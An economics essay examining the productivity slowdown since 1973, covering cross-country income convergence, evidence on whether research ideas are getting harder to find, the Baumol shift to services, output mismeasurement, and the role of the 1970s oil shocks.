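A positive k means that poorer countries grow faster. Economists call this unconditional convergence, because the regression does not control for differences in schooling or government. Studies in the 1990s found no such tendency. If anything, rich countries had grown faster since 1960, so the postwar boom in Europe and Japan was catch-up within a small group of countries.

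Patel and colleagues found that poorer countries began growing faster than richer ones, on average, in the mid-1990s. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but only 9 times in 2017. Middle-income countries grew fastest, which counts against the idea that countries get stuck at middle income. The share of low-income countries whose income shrank over a decade fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s and 2010s. But catch-up was very slow. Across 124 countries, its estimated speed from 2000 to 2019 was about 0.4% a year. At that rate, an average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income level. American states catch up at about 2% a year, so they need about 35 years.

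In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Kremer, Willis and You found a similar result using growth over successive ten-year periods. Incomes diverged by 0.5% a year in 1985–95 and converged by 0.7% a year in 2005–15. The change came partly from faster growth in poorer countries and partly from slower growth in the richest quarter, which does not raise world growth. Meanwhile, catch-up among the richer countries, which had been strong from 1965 to 1995, stopped.

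Acemoglu and Molina (2021), in *Converging to Converge?*, dispute that anything important changed. They let each country have its own fixed long-run income level, as in the version of the equation with a ceiling. They find that countries have closed at least 10% of the gap to their own levels each year since the 1960s. Kremer and colleagues accept that result but reply that fixed levels absorb the differences between rich and poor countries, which a study of convergence is meant to explain. When they let the levels vary by decade, they find that the levels have moved closer together since 1990. Kremer and colleagues seem right, since a poor country that quickly reaches a low long-run level has not caught up with rich ones. Their results don't explain why the levels rose or whether they will keep rising.

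Figures since 2020 are discouraging. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), developing economies other than China and India are heading for nearly a decade without progress towards rich-country incomes. An earlier World Bank analysis dates the stall to the early 2010s, before the pandemic. In the poorest countries the gap has grown, by about 10% between 2019 and 2025 on the World Bank's figures. Lichtenberg reports that a quarter of developing economies will end 2026 poorer than they were before the pandemic. Sub-Saharan Africa has done badly for much longer, with growth of only 0.8% a year per person since 1990, half the world rate, according to Cust, Collier and Rivera-Ballesteros, in *Are the Poorest Catching Up?*

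The regressions give Togo the same weight as China, but countries with more output have a larger effect on world growth. China's output per person rose from 29.2% of the American level in 2021 to 33.5% in 2026, according to Basis Point Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling*, and India is gaining more slowly. If China follows the equation, its growth bonus from catching up will shrink as Europe's did, and this time the next large group of lagging countries has not yet started to catch up.

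## Measures of research effort and its results

A country catching up can grow quickly only until it nears the technological frontier, so the world's long-run growth depends on how fast researchers advance that frontier. American research effort has multiplied since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. Economists often describe this as ideas getting harder to find. The phrase can mean that each further percentage gain in technology requires more research than the last, that the easy ideas ran low at a particular time, or that growth slowed for this reason. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but it does little to explain the slowdown of the 1970s, because the research required for each gain can rise for a century while growth stays constant.

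### The American economy as a whole

Research productivity is the percentage growth in technology per unit of research effort. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 2% a year, and 30 years later it takes 4,000 to improve it at the same rate, research productivity has fallen by three-quarters.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates this ratio for the American economy and for several products, diseases and groups of firms. The figures here come from the paper's 2017 version. For the economy, the researchers divide average TFP growth in each decade by research effort. They measure effort as spending on research, software and other creative work, divided by the average pay of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of graduates the money could hire, so higher salaries don't count as more research.

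Research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while total factor productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort in that time to keep growth constant.

The same figures give an estimate of β, the strength of diminishing returns to research. If twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast, β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. Research productivity fell about 5% a year while technology grew about 1.5%, and Bloom and colleagues get a β of 3.4. If colleges now admit less able students than before, average graduate pay has risen more slowly than the pay of a researcher of given ability, and research effort has grown less than it seems. The *Online Appendix*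 (2019) reports a β of about 2.5 with two other wage measures.

The number of researchers shows a similar trend to research spending. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website Roots of Progress, quotes Jones's finding that the United States had under 200,000 research scientists and engineers in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987, an increase of about 4.4% a year. The OECD counts of researchers used in the growth accounts also rose quickly, whether or not China and Russia are included.

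### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Research as a whole can stay as productive as ever while each product gets harder to improve, if inventors keep creating new kinds of product. The total for the economy includes new products, and it suggests that research has become less productive overall. But that total depends on TFP, a poor measure of invention, so Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation in areas where they could observe results more directly. Where the table gives two numbers for a crop, the first counts only research on better seeds and the second adds research on protecting the crop.

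| Case | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3 | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9 / −6.2 | 7.2 / 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3 / −4.4 | 6.3 / 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4 / +1.3 | 2.5 / −0.9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1 / −3.3 | 6.8 / 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | – |
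| Cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7 | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2 | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |
| Listed firms, by sales per worker | three decades | −4.5 | 1.1 |

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or 35% a year. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. But dividing the 6.8% annual fall in research productivity by 35% growth gives a β of only 0.2, the lowest of any case in which research productivity fell. A given percentage gain in chip density therefore makes the next one only slightly harder. Research productivity fell fast because firms added researchers so fast, presumably since better chips are useful almost everywhere.

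According to the magazine Asterisk, crop yields grew about 1.5% a year, while research on them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Cotton is the exception, because research on it became more productive when measured with the wider measure of research.

For diseases, Bloom and colleagues divide the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, this ratio fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006, and for breast cancer it fell from around 16 to less than one. Both ratios had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder. New drugs per unit of research effort fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that by 2014 the total decline since 1970 was a factor of five.

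The firm data are more representative but less precise. Among 469 listed companies with data for three decades, research productivity rose in only 12%. But the calculation uses sales growth to measure new ideas and leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Firms also tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger, so some of this decline would appear even if ideas were as easy to find as ever. According to the blog Nintil, a follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020) used the same method outside the United States and got the same result.

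There are good reasons to expect gains to require more research effort over time. A new drug is worth selling only if it is better than existing drugs, so each success raises the standard the next one must meet. Inventors also have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of their teams have both increased.

### Objections to the measure

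Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021), in a critique of the Bloom study, argue that economists should never use TFP to measure innovation. TFP is a residual, and it falls in most recessions even though no technology is lost. This is a serious problem over any single decade, but it matters less over eighty years because research effort rose so much. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, TFP would now be growing by more than 30% a year, and no plausible measurement error could hide growth that fast.

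The crop figures have a similar weakness, since they measure what farmers harvest. Asterisk points out that if researchers bred better seeds and farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and research would wrongly appear to be at fault. This problem can't affect the chip figures, which measure the density that firms achieved.

Other critics question whether research results should be measured in percentage gains. An essay published by the OECD gives an example in which the growth of crop yields slows from 1.5% a year to 1%. This happens if a field's yield rises by 1.5 bushels every year, from 100 bushels to 150, even though the same research still adds the same amount of food. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the same doubt. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But percentages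 are the right measure for explaining why the world's growth rate stopped rising.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year, although research takes years to pay off. Old knowledge also loses value, for instance when pests adapt to a crop, so some research only keeps yields from falling. If effort grows 4.3% a year, correcting for a 20-year delay more than doubles research productivity in every year but leaves its rate of decline unchanged. The loss of old knowledge is a stronger objection, because a growing share of research may go into offsetting it.

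### Why rising costs do not explain a break

None of these objections overturns the basic finding for the economy as a whole. But in the growth models, growth can be steady even when β is positive. If β is 3.4 and research effort grows 4.3% a year, technology grows 1.3% a year indefinitely. Growth falls only if research effort grows more slowly or ideas suddenly become harder to find.

Slower growth in research effort is unlikely to have caused the drop, because it would have acted too gradually and the long-run counts show no slowdown before 1973. A pause in the 1970s might not show up in an average for 1950–87, but it would have come too late to be the cause.

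If harder ideas caused the slowdown, researchers would also have had to become at least a quarter less effective within a few years, because American growth per person fell by more than a quarter after 1973. The effect of a one-time loss like that would fade as long as effort kept growing 4.3% a year, so growth that started 25% below normal would be 14% below after 16 years and 8% below after 32. A lasting rise in β would lower growth permanently, but too gradually. If β went from 3 to 4, growth would end up a quarter lower, but in the first year it would slip only from 2% to about 1.97%. A sudden drop that lasted for decades therefore requires either a one-time loss and a rise in β at the same time, or some cause other than harder ideas.

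Bloom and colleagues' figures can be split into periods to look for such a jump. Research productivity fell about 5% a year between the 1930s and the 1960s, 7.5% a year between the 1960s and the 1980s, and 2.5% a year between the 1980s and the 2000s. Using the apparent jump in the middle period to explain the slowdown would be circular, because anything that lowers TFP growth, such as an oil shock, also lowers measured research productivity. The last figure is more informative, because research productivity should have kept falling quickly if β had risen for good. A fall of 2.5% a year, with technology growing at 1.5% or a little less, implies a β of roughly 2, which is lower than the average for the whole period.

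### Gordon's one-time inventions

Gordon's "one big wave" of inventions offers a reason why ideas might have become harder to find around 1970 in particular. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he uses examples from daily life to explain why the gains from these inventions cannot be repeated. Once a house has running water, a sewer connection and electric light, better taps and lamps add little. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, but ordinary airliners have flown no faster since about 1960. Washing machines and piped water removed much of the housework that had kept women from paid jobs, which a country can do only once. In Gordon's figures, American TFP grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as between 1920 and 1970.

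This is the best argument for a jump because it identifies what ran out and when, which a steady rise in the cost of research can't do. It also explains the long boom before 1970 through the inventions alone.

Gordon's dates are flexible, which weakens his argument. Electric light and the petrol engine arrived around 1880, and the fastest productivity growth came between 40 and 90 years later. Gordon reasonably explains the delay by the time it took to wire homes and build roads. But if the delay can be any length, the main benefits of more recent inventions may still be to come.

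Gordon's one testable prediction was that the productivity boom of 1996–2004 was temporary, and that growth would at best return to its pace of 1973–96. American output per hour did grow slowly in the decade after 2004, but this is only mild support because other explanations for the slowdown led to much the same prediction. A better test would compare the importance of inventions before and after 1970 using a measure other than economic growth, and patents are the obvious choice.

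### Patents as a measure of ideas

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) studies the link between research spending and patents separately from the link between patents and growth. A single ratio of growth to research cannot show which link has weakened. The paper matches American patents from 1977 to 2021 to the Census Bureau's records of private employers, so its data include the many inventive firms that are not listed on a stock exchange.

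Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their starting level. Patents could have become more numerous but more trivial, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Citations and breakthroughs per research dollar also ended higher than they began, although breakthroughs surged and then fell sharply in between. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by nearly 5% in the 2010s.

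Listed companies had fewer patents per dollar at the end than at the start, which fits better with Bloom and colleagues. But listed companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30%, as software and professional services firms replaced them. Studies of listed manufacturers therefore leave out a growing part of American invention.

The second link, between patents and growth in sales per worker, didn't weaken either. In 1977–82, if a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. In 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that patenting firms had in common, and that their own patents, size and age don't predict, rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily.

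This decline began long after 1973, however, and by the end of the period it had only brought the common part of growth back to about its 1977–82 level. The decline may help explain the slowdown of the mid-2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms now learn less from one another's ideas, perhaps because large firms have become better at shutting rivals out. They also note that they count only sales by American establishments, while many firms now design products at home and make them abroad. Asterisk blames markets more directly, citing research finding that efficient firms no longer gain market share as they once did and lagging firms no longer catch up with the leaders.

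These results refute Bloom and colleagues only if patents measure how much new ideas contribute to economic growth. Firms keep many inventions secret, and patents differ enormously in value. The patent office may also have become more generous, but that alone should have weakened the link between patents and firms' growth, which instead strengthened. However, a firm with more patents may grow by taking customers from a rival, which adds nothing to the economy's total. Patents could therefore be strongly linked to firms' growth even if new ideas contribute less to the growth of the whole economy than they once did.

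Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar of research spending, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. If patents per dollar never change, β for patents is 1, because a constant research budget adds the same number of patents every year. If patents per dollar rise by half while the stock of patents doubles, β is about 0.4, and the stock still can't keep growing at a constant rate unless research effort grows.

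The estimates can even be made to agree. Suppose β for patents is 1, and a 1% larger stock of patents raises productivity by 0.3%, which is between Fort and colleagues' early estimate of 0.12% and their late estimate of 0.37%. A 1% rise in productivity then requires about 3.3% more patents, so β for productivity is about 3.3, almost exactly Bloom and colleagues' figure. The match is partly luck, because comparing firms leaves out what they learn from one another, and including that would lower β. But the calculation shows that patents per research dollar can hold steady while percentage growth in productivity gets much harder to achieve.

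Neither study settles whether Gordon is right about 1970. Fort and colleagues' panel starts in 1977, after the drop. Their breakthrough measure covers patents since 1836, but it removes each year's average, so it can identify a period's outstanding patents but can't show whether the typical patent has become less original. They report that the total stock of patents has grown in waves over the past hundred years, with no steady decline, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage of things to patent.

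The closest evidence on the date comes from Hausman, Hall and Griliches (1984), which followed 128 listed firms from 1968 to 1974. As Fort and colleagues read its estimates, the increase in patents that came with 10% more research fell from 4.8% to 3.4%. Other economists at the time also found that patents per researcher were falling. A sudden increase in the difficulty of research would produce this pattern, but the sample is small, and the later rise among all firms suggests that the loss wasn't permanent.

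### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer another way to judge originality. Biologists who cite Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA rarely cite the work it replaced, whereas a paper that refines an accepted theory usually appears in reference lists alongside the theory. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, used this difference to score 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The score is

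(later works citing only the paper − later works citing both the paper and its sources) / all later works citing either

The CD index measures how disruptive a paper or patent is on a scale from −1 to 1. A high score means that later work tends to cite the paper or patent without citing its sources. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80–90% for patents between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same, however, so the average fell because the number of less disruptive works grew.

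*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no sources for a paper, no later work can cite both the paper and its sources, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are much more common in records of older papers. Holst and colleagues found that the decline largely disappears without these entries. Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains after allowing for them.

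Reference lists have also grown longer, which makes a later work more likely to cite at least one of a paper's sources. This lowers the score even if papers are as original as before, and better records would not correct it. Researchers still dispute the size of the decline, but its timing limits how much of the slowdown in growth it can explain. In Park, Leahey and Funk's results, disruptiveness fell from 1945 onwards, and it fell faster in the earlier decades, when productivity in the rich countries was growing at the highest rates on record.

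## Industry accounts and the shift to services

The Baumol effect slows growth as work and spending shift to services whose productivity rises slowly, even if research gets no harder. In the United States, this shift has lowered productivity growth by about a quarter of a percentage point a year since 1949. But it lowered growth no more in the 1970s than in the 1960s, so it can't explain the drop around 1973.

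### Baumol's argument

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, distinguished activities in which labour is only a means to a product from those in which the labour is itself the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep cutting those hours. But parents judge a school partly by class size, and a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, however much technology improves.

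Suppose productivity grows 3% a year in manufacturing and 0.5% in teaching. Teachers can take other jobs, so schools have to raise pay about as fast as factories do. If pay rises 3% a year, the labour cost of a manufactured good stays the same, because each worker makes 3% more. The labour cost of a lesson rises by about 2.5% a year, because each teacher's output grows only 0.5%. After 34 years, the cost of a lesson relative to a manufactured good is 2.3 times what it was, even though productivity in teaching has also risen.

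The effect on growth depends on how buyers respond. If they keep buying goods and services in the same proportions, spending on services rises with their price. Suppose each sector starts with half of all spending. After those 34 years, services take 70%. Average productivity growth is each sector's growth weighted by its share of spending, so it falls from

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 1.75%

to

0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 1.25%

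Neither sector has slowed, but average growth is half a point lower. If the shift continues, the average approaches 0.5%, the rate of the slower sector. In Baumol's own version, productivity in the slower sector doesn't grow at all, and with a constant labour force the economy grows at

r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

where r is productivity growth in the faster sector, t is time in years, and K is the number of workers in the slower sector for each worker in the faster one at the start. The formula is simply r multiplied by the share of workers still in the faster sector. As they leave, growth falls towards zero.

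All this requires demand to respond little to price. The ratio of spending on services to spending on goods changes in proportion to

(price of services relative to goods)^(1−ε)

where ε is the percentage by which people cut their purchases of services, relative to goods, when the relative price rises by 1%. The example assumes an ε of zero. If ε is 1, people cut their purchases just enough to keep spending shares constant, and average growth stays at 1.75%. If it is above 1, they abandon the slower sector and average growth rises. Even when buyers do respond to price, the share of services can still grow if people spend more of their income on them as they get richer.

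Baumol expected the outcome to vary between services. He thought families would keep paying for college because so many good jobs required a degree. But rising costs had already turned hand-made furniture into a luxury and almost ended the building of stately houses. An industry that shrinks like this does not slow the economy's growth, however little its own productivity improves.

### The size of the effect

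In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) tested the argument on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Prices rose faster in the industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol had predicted. But the output of those industries also fell relative to the rest of the economy, so buyers had not kept to fixed proportions. Growth therefore slowed less than in Baumol's extreme case. Nordhaus estimated the loss of growth at 0.27 to 0.89 percentage points a year, depending on the method.

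Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, got a smaller figure. They recalculated American TFP growth as if each of 63 industries had kept the share of output it had in 1948–52. The difference from actual growth is the cost of the shift. They did the same for labour productivity, counting an hour of better-paid work as more labour. All figures are in per cent or percentage points a year, and a negative cost means that the shift raised growth:

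| Period | Actual TFP growth | TFP growth with early shares | Cost of the shift: TFP | Cost of the shift: labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–59 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| 1959–69 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1969–79 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| 1979–89 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 1989–99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 2009–19 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
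| 1949–2019 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Without the shift to services, total factor productivity would have been 18% higher by 2019. The shift reduced labour productivity less, partly because many slowly improving industries already had high output per worker, so workers moving into them raised the average. These industries also added capital faster than others.

The two studies' results differ partly because they compare different industry mixes. Nordhaus compared the mix at the start of the period with the mix at the end, when the shift was complete. Duernecker and colleagues compared the early mix with the actual mix in each year, which better measures how much the shift reduced growth over the period.

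A rough check supports the lower figures. Goods fell from 45% of American output in 1947 to 20% in 2019, and labour productivity grew about 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services. Moving 25% of the economy from the faster group to the slower one lowers average growth by about 0.2 points.

The gap in productivity growth between goods and services is fairly small because productivity rises quickly in many services. Duernecker and colleagues split 37 service industries into a fast and a slow group. Labour productivity grew 2.35% a year in the fast group, 2.05% in goods and 0.33% in the slow group. It grew 4.7% a year in broadcasting and telecommunications and 0.1% in hospitals and nursing homes, but fell 0.5% a year in restaurants and bars.

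Baumol believed that an industry's technology largely determines which group it belongs to, and he used retailing as an example of a service that could not keep improving. But productivity in American retail trade grew 2.1% a year between 1947 and 2019, faster than in the economy as a whole. Fifteen of the 37 service industries changed groups between the first and second halves of the period, though they produced only about a fifth of service output. An industry's slow growth in one period therefore only imperfectly predicts its later growth.

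Buyers substitute much less readily between goods and services than between fast and slow services. Duernecker and colleagues estimate an ε of 0.27 between goods and services, so people change their purchases little when services become more expensive. With that figure, the shift in the two-sector example takes 47 years instead of 34, if rising incomes have no effect. Between fast and slow services, ε is about 1.03. The slow group's share of spending on services rose until the 1970s and then levelled off, because its rising prices offset richer people's tendency to buy more from it.

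The shift to services is therefore likely to slow growth only a little further. In the main projection, American labour productivity grows 0.81% a year in 2019–39 and 0.74% in 2069–89. Goods now make up only 20% of the economy, so they can't lose another 25% of it, and slow services do not take over the rest. An ε of 1.03 is too close to 1 to show that fast services will come to dominate, but Baumol's limit of zero growth looks very remote. The shift may slow growth more in Europe. Duernecker and Sanchez-Martinez (2021) expect its drag on growth to shrink quickly in the United States but not in Europe, where some of the slowest services have expanded a great deal.

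### Why the shift does not explain 1973

The shift to services makes growth fall from one decade to the next only if it takes more off growth than before. If it takes off 0.2 percentage points in every decade, growth is lower than it would otherwise be but doesn't fall. In an earlier draft, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2012) compared an average reduction of 0.2–0.3 points with a one-point fall in labour productivity growth, and concluded that the reduction amounted to 20–30% of the fall. That comparison overstates the shift's importance for the 1970s.

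In Duernecker and colleagues' later figures by decade, TFP growth fell by 0.75 points between the 1960s and the 1970s with the actual industry mix and by 0.77 points with the early mix, so the shift to services explains none of the drop. The shift even raised labour productivity growth in the 1970s. They think this was probably because higher oil prices cut value added most in the industries that were shrinking anyway.

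The shift had a larger effect in the 1980s. With the early industry mix, TFP growth would have recovered to 0.76%, but it fell further, to 0.28%. The shift accounts for about a third of the fall from the 1960s. It helps explain why productivity growth stayed low after the shock of the 1970s, but not why it first dropped.

In Baumol's model, average growth cannot drop suddenly. In the two-sector example, it falls fastest when the sectors are equally large, and then by only 0.016 percentage points a year, or less than 0.1 points in five years. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson 2016) reports that growth in American output per hour fell from 2.7% a year in 1947–73 to 1.5% in 1974–94. A drop that large over a few years has to come from slower growth within industries.

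Industry data confirm this. Nordhaus (2004), in *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown*, built industry accounts going back to 1948 and found that the slowdown was centred in the most energy-intensive industries. The largest falls were in pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005). Pipelines had the fastest productivity growth of any American service over the whole postwar period, so a shift of workers into slow-growing industries can hardly explain the slowdown.

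The shift should also have slowed the United States, the richest country, before western Europe and Japan, but American growth fell least.

The shift to services did not cause the slowdown of the mid-2000s either. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) held industry shares at their 1987 levels and got almost the same TFP growth in every period as with actual shares. About two-thirds of industries slowed after 2004. Since 2007, TFP has grown faster in hard-to-measure industries, most of them services, than in the rest of the economy. In the table, the shift lowers labour productivity growth by an average of 0.14 points before 1999 and 0.20 points afterwards. The difference is only 0.06 points, so Vollrath's estimate that the shift took 0.2 points off growth after 2000 looks high.

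The table shows no sign that the shift to services hid an acceleration within industries. TFP growth with the early industry mix peaked at 1.3% in the 1960s and has stayed below 0.9% since, rather than rising from decade to decade. These data start in 1949, long after growth at the frontier had levelled off, so they can't show whether changes in the industry mix mattered before then. Baumol's mechanism would still make any future acceleration harder, because the industries that improve fastest keep losing weight in the average. The weak links that could limit growth from AI are an example of the same problem.

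### Growth that the statistics miss

Some of the slow productivity growth in services may be measurement error, because statisticians can count restaurant meals more easily than they can judge the food. Duernecker and colleagues give the example of expensive restaurants replacing cheap ones. The expensive restaurants employ more staff per meal, so if the statistics include the extra staff but not the better food, measured productivity falls even if true productivity doesn't. In that case, Baumol's effect is weaker than it looks, because productivity in the expanding services grows faster than measured.

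Errors of this kind can also create a false slowdown. Suppose the statistics miss quality gains of 1% a year in services. If services' share of the economy then rises by 10 percentage points, measured growth falls by 0.1 points even though actual growth hasn't changed. But this effect is as gradual as the shift to services. To explain the drop of 1.2 points after 1973 in an economy that was 60% services, the annual growth missed in services would have had to jump by 2 percentage points at about that date.

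The best evidence for such a jump comes from the economist Zvi Griliches. As Byrne and colleagues report, he pointed out in 1994 that the slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure. Nordhaus's results for pipelines and oil extraction count against this explanation, because those industries belong to transport and mining, which Byrne and colleagues class as well measured. Nordhaus also judged that the slowdown was still present after three decades of data revisions.

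A newer version of the argument concerns the slowdown of the mid-2000s. Much of the value of smartphones, search engines and social networks never enters GDP because people pay little or nothing for them. But missing value can explain a slowdown only if the amount missed has grown, and statisticians were already missing a lot in the 1990s. Video recorders and mobile phones, for example, entered the American consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, by which time their prices had fallen by around 80%.

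Byrne and colleagues corrected the official price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and counted more of firms' spending on intangible assets as investment. These corrections raise productivity growth both before and after 2004, but they raise it more in 1995–2004 because the United States still made many of its own computers then. Byrne and colleagues also made rough allowances for better internet access, online shopping, cheap imports and new drilling methods, which together shrink the slowdown by about 0.2 points. After all the adjustments, labour productivity growth slowed slightly more than in the official figures, and the slowdown in TFP growth hardly changed.

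Free digital services are harder to include in productivity figures, because people mainly spend time on them rather than money. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh estimated the monetary value of that time and found gains equal to about 0.3 percentage points a year of business productivity growth. Byrne and colleagues exclude these gains, arguing that an evening online, like playing football with one's children, makes life better without raising what firms produce in an hour. People interested in living standards may still want to count the gains, but they equal only about a sixth of the slowdown in the growth of business output per hour, which was more than 1.75 points.

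Syverson asks how much value the statistics would have to be missing to explain the productivity slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace, American output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 a person. Most estimates of the internet's benefits are based on what households pay for broadband and how much more they would be willing to pay. In 2015 terms, these range from $17 billion to $132 billion a year. The largest estimate also counts the value of people's time, using a method by Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow. Syverson applied it generously, valuing almost 11 hours of leisure a day at the average after-tax wage, even for people without jobs. The gain since 2004 came to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

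The missing output is also very large compared with the industries that would have had to produce it. Real value added in computer manufacturing, information and computer services rose from about $850 billion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015, in 2015 prices. To account for all the missing output, it would have had to reach $4.1 trillion. These industries' prices would have had to fall by 65% over the period, rather than the roughly 15% in official figures.

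Other countries provide a test that doesn't depend on putting a value on anyone's time. Between 1995–2004 and 2005–14, growth in output per hour slowed in 29 of 30 countries, all but Spain. If unmeasured digital services explained this, growth should have slowed most where people use or produce the most digital technology. Syverson finds no relation between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the share of digital industries in the economy.

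Since 2004, national income has exceeded measured output by an average of 0.4% of GDP, as it would if firms were paying workers to make things that they give away. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and the extra income went to profits, not wages. None of Syverson's tests is decisive alone, but together they make mismeasurement unlikely to be the main cause. Both studies end around 2015, so unmeasured gains could have grown since.

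### Slower growth as a sign of success

The two-sector example illustrates Vollrath's argument that people move to services because they have become rich. After 34 years, the share of workers in manufacturing has fallen from 50% to 30%, but each worker there produces 2.8 times as much as before. Services have 40% more workers, and each produces 19% more. The total workforce is unchanged, but output of goods and output of services have each risen by two-thirds. Lessons cost far more relative to goods than they did at the start, but people can afford more of both because a lesson takes less work to produce than it used to, and goods take much less.

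Baumol's effect is usually called "cost disease", but that name is misleading if people prefer to spend their gains on services. Duernecker and colleagues note that the shift can be an efficient outcome in a healthy economy, though they don't test whether it is. A government could raise measured growth by making people buy more goods and fewer services, but those people would get less of what they want.

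Baumol was more worried in 1967, because many of these services depend on taxes or donations. A city has to raise more money every year just to run the same schools, and voters may see the rising bill as waste and refuse to pay it. Theatres and fine restaurants might survive only as luxuries or amateur activities. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* adds that when incomes become more unequal, poorer households may be unable to afford some personal services, even though the country as a whole can.

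Even where the shift to services is a success, it accounts for only about a third of the fall in American TFP growth between the 1960s and the 1980s. The rest came from slower productivity growth within industries, which leaves people with fewer goods and services than they could otherwise have had.

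## Oil shocks and energy use

Productivity growth in the 1970s slowed within industries, most of all in those that supply energy or use a lot of it. Two claims build on this: that the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 caused the slowdown, and that energy use per person stopped growing at about the same time, which has held back the rich economies ever since. The oil shocks probably explain much of how the slowdown began, but not why it continued after oil became cheaper. The case for a lasting energy limit is weaker, because Americans have become much richer since 1973 without using more energy per person.

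### How much damage expensive oil can do

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut exports during a war with Israel, and the price of crude rose from about $3 a barrel that year to nearly $12 in 1974. It rose again around the time of the Iranian Revolution, from $14 in 1978 to $37 in 1980.

Many economists doubt that this could have slowed growth for long, because energy is a small part of what firms spend. A firm keeps buying energy until another dollar's worth adds only a dollar to output. A small cut in energy use therefore has roughly this effect:

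percentage fall in output = energy's share of costs × percentage fall in energy use

If energy is 4% of costs and firms use a fifth less of it, output falls once, by 0.8%. Growth that is one percentage point slower for ten years leaves output about 10% lower. With an exponent of 0.04 on energy, firms would have to cut their energy use by 93% to lose that much output through energy alone. The textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth* makes the same comparison for the whole slowdown. By its figures, the slowdown had reduced US output by more than a quarter by the mid-1990s, while energy was less than 4% of a typical firm's costs.

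The 0.8% is somewhat too low because energy becomes more valuable as firms run short of it. If the price has to triple before firms cut their use by a fifth, the last units they give up are worth about three times as much as the first. Allowing for this raises the loss to about 1.5%. Importing countries also pay more for the oil they still buy, which makes people poorer but not less productive.

Anyone who blames oil for the slowdown therefore has to explain how a small loss became a large one. The economist Martin Baily argued in 1981 that expensive energy had made many machines obsolete. Firms scrapped energy-intensive equipment or used it less, but the statistics still counted it as capital, so the lost output looked like a fall in TFP. If capital earns a third of income, losing a tenth of the capital stock reduces output by about 3%.

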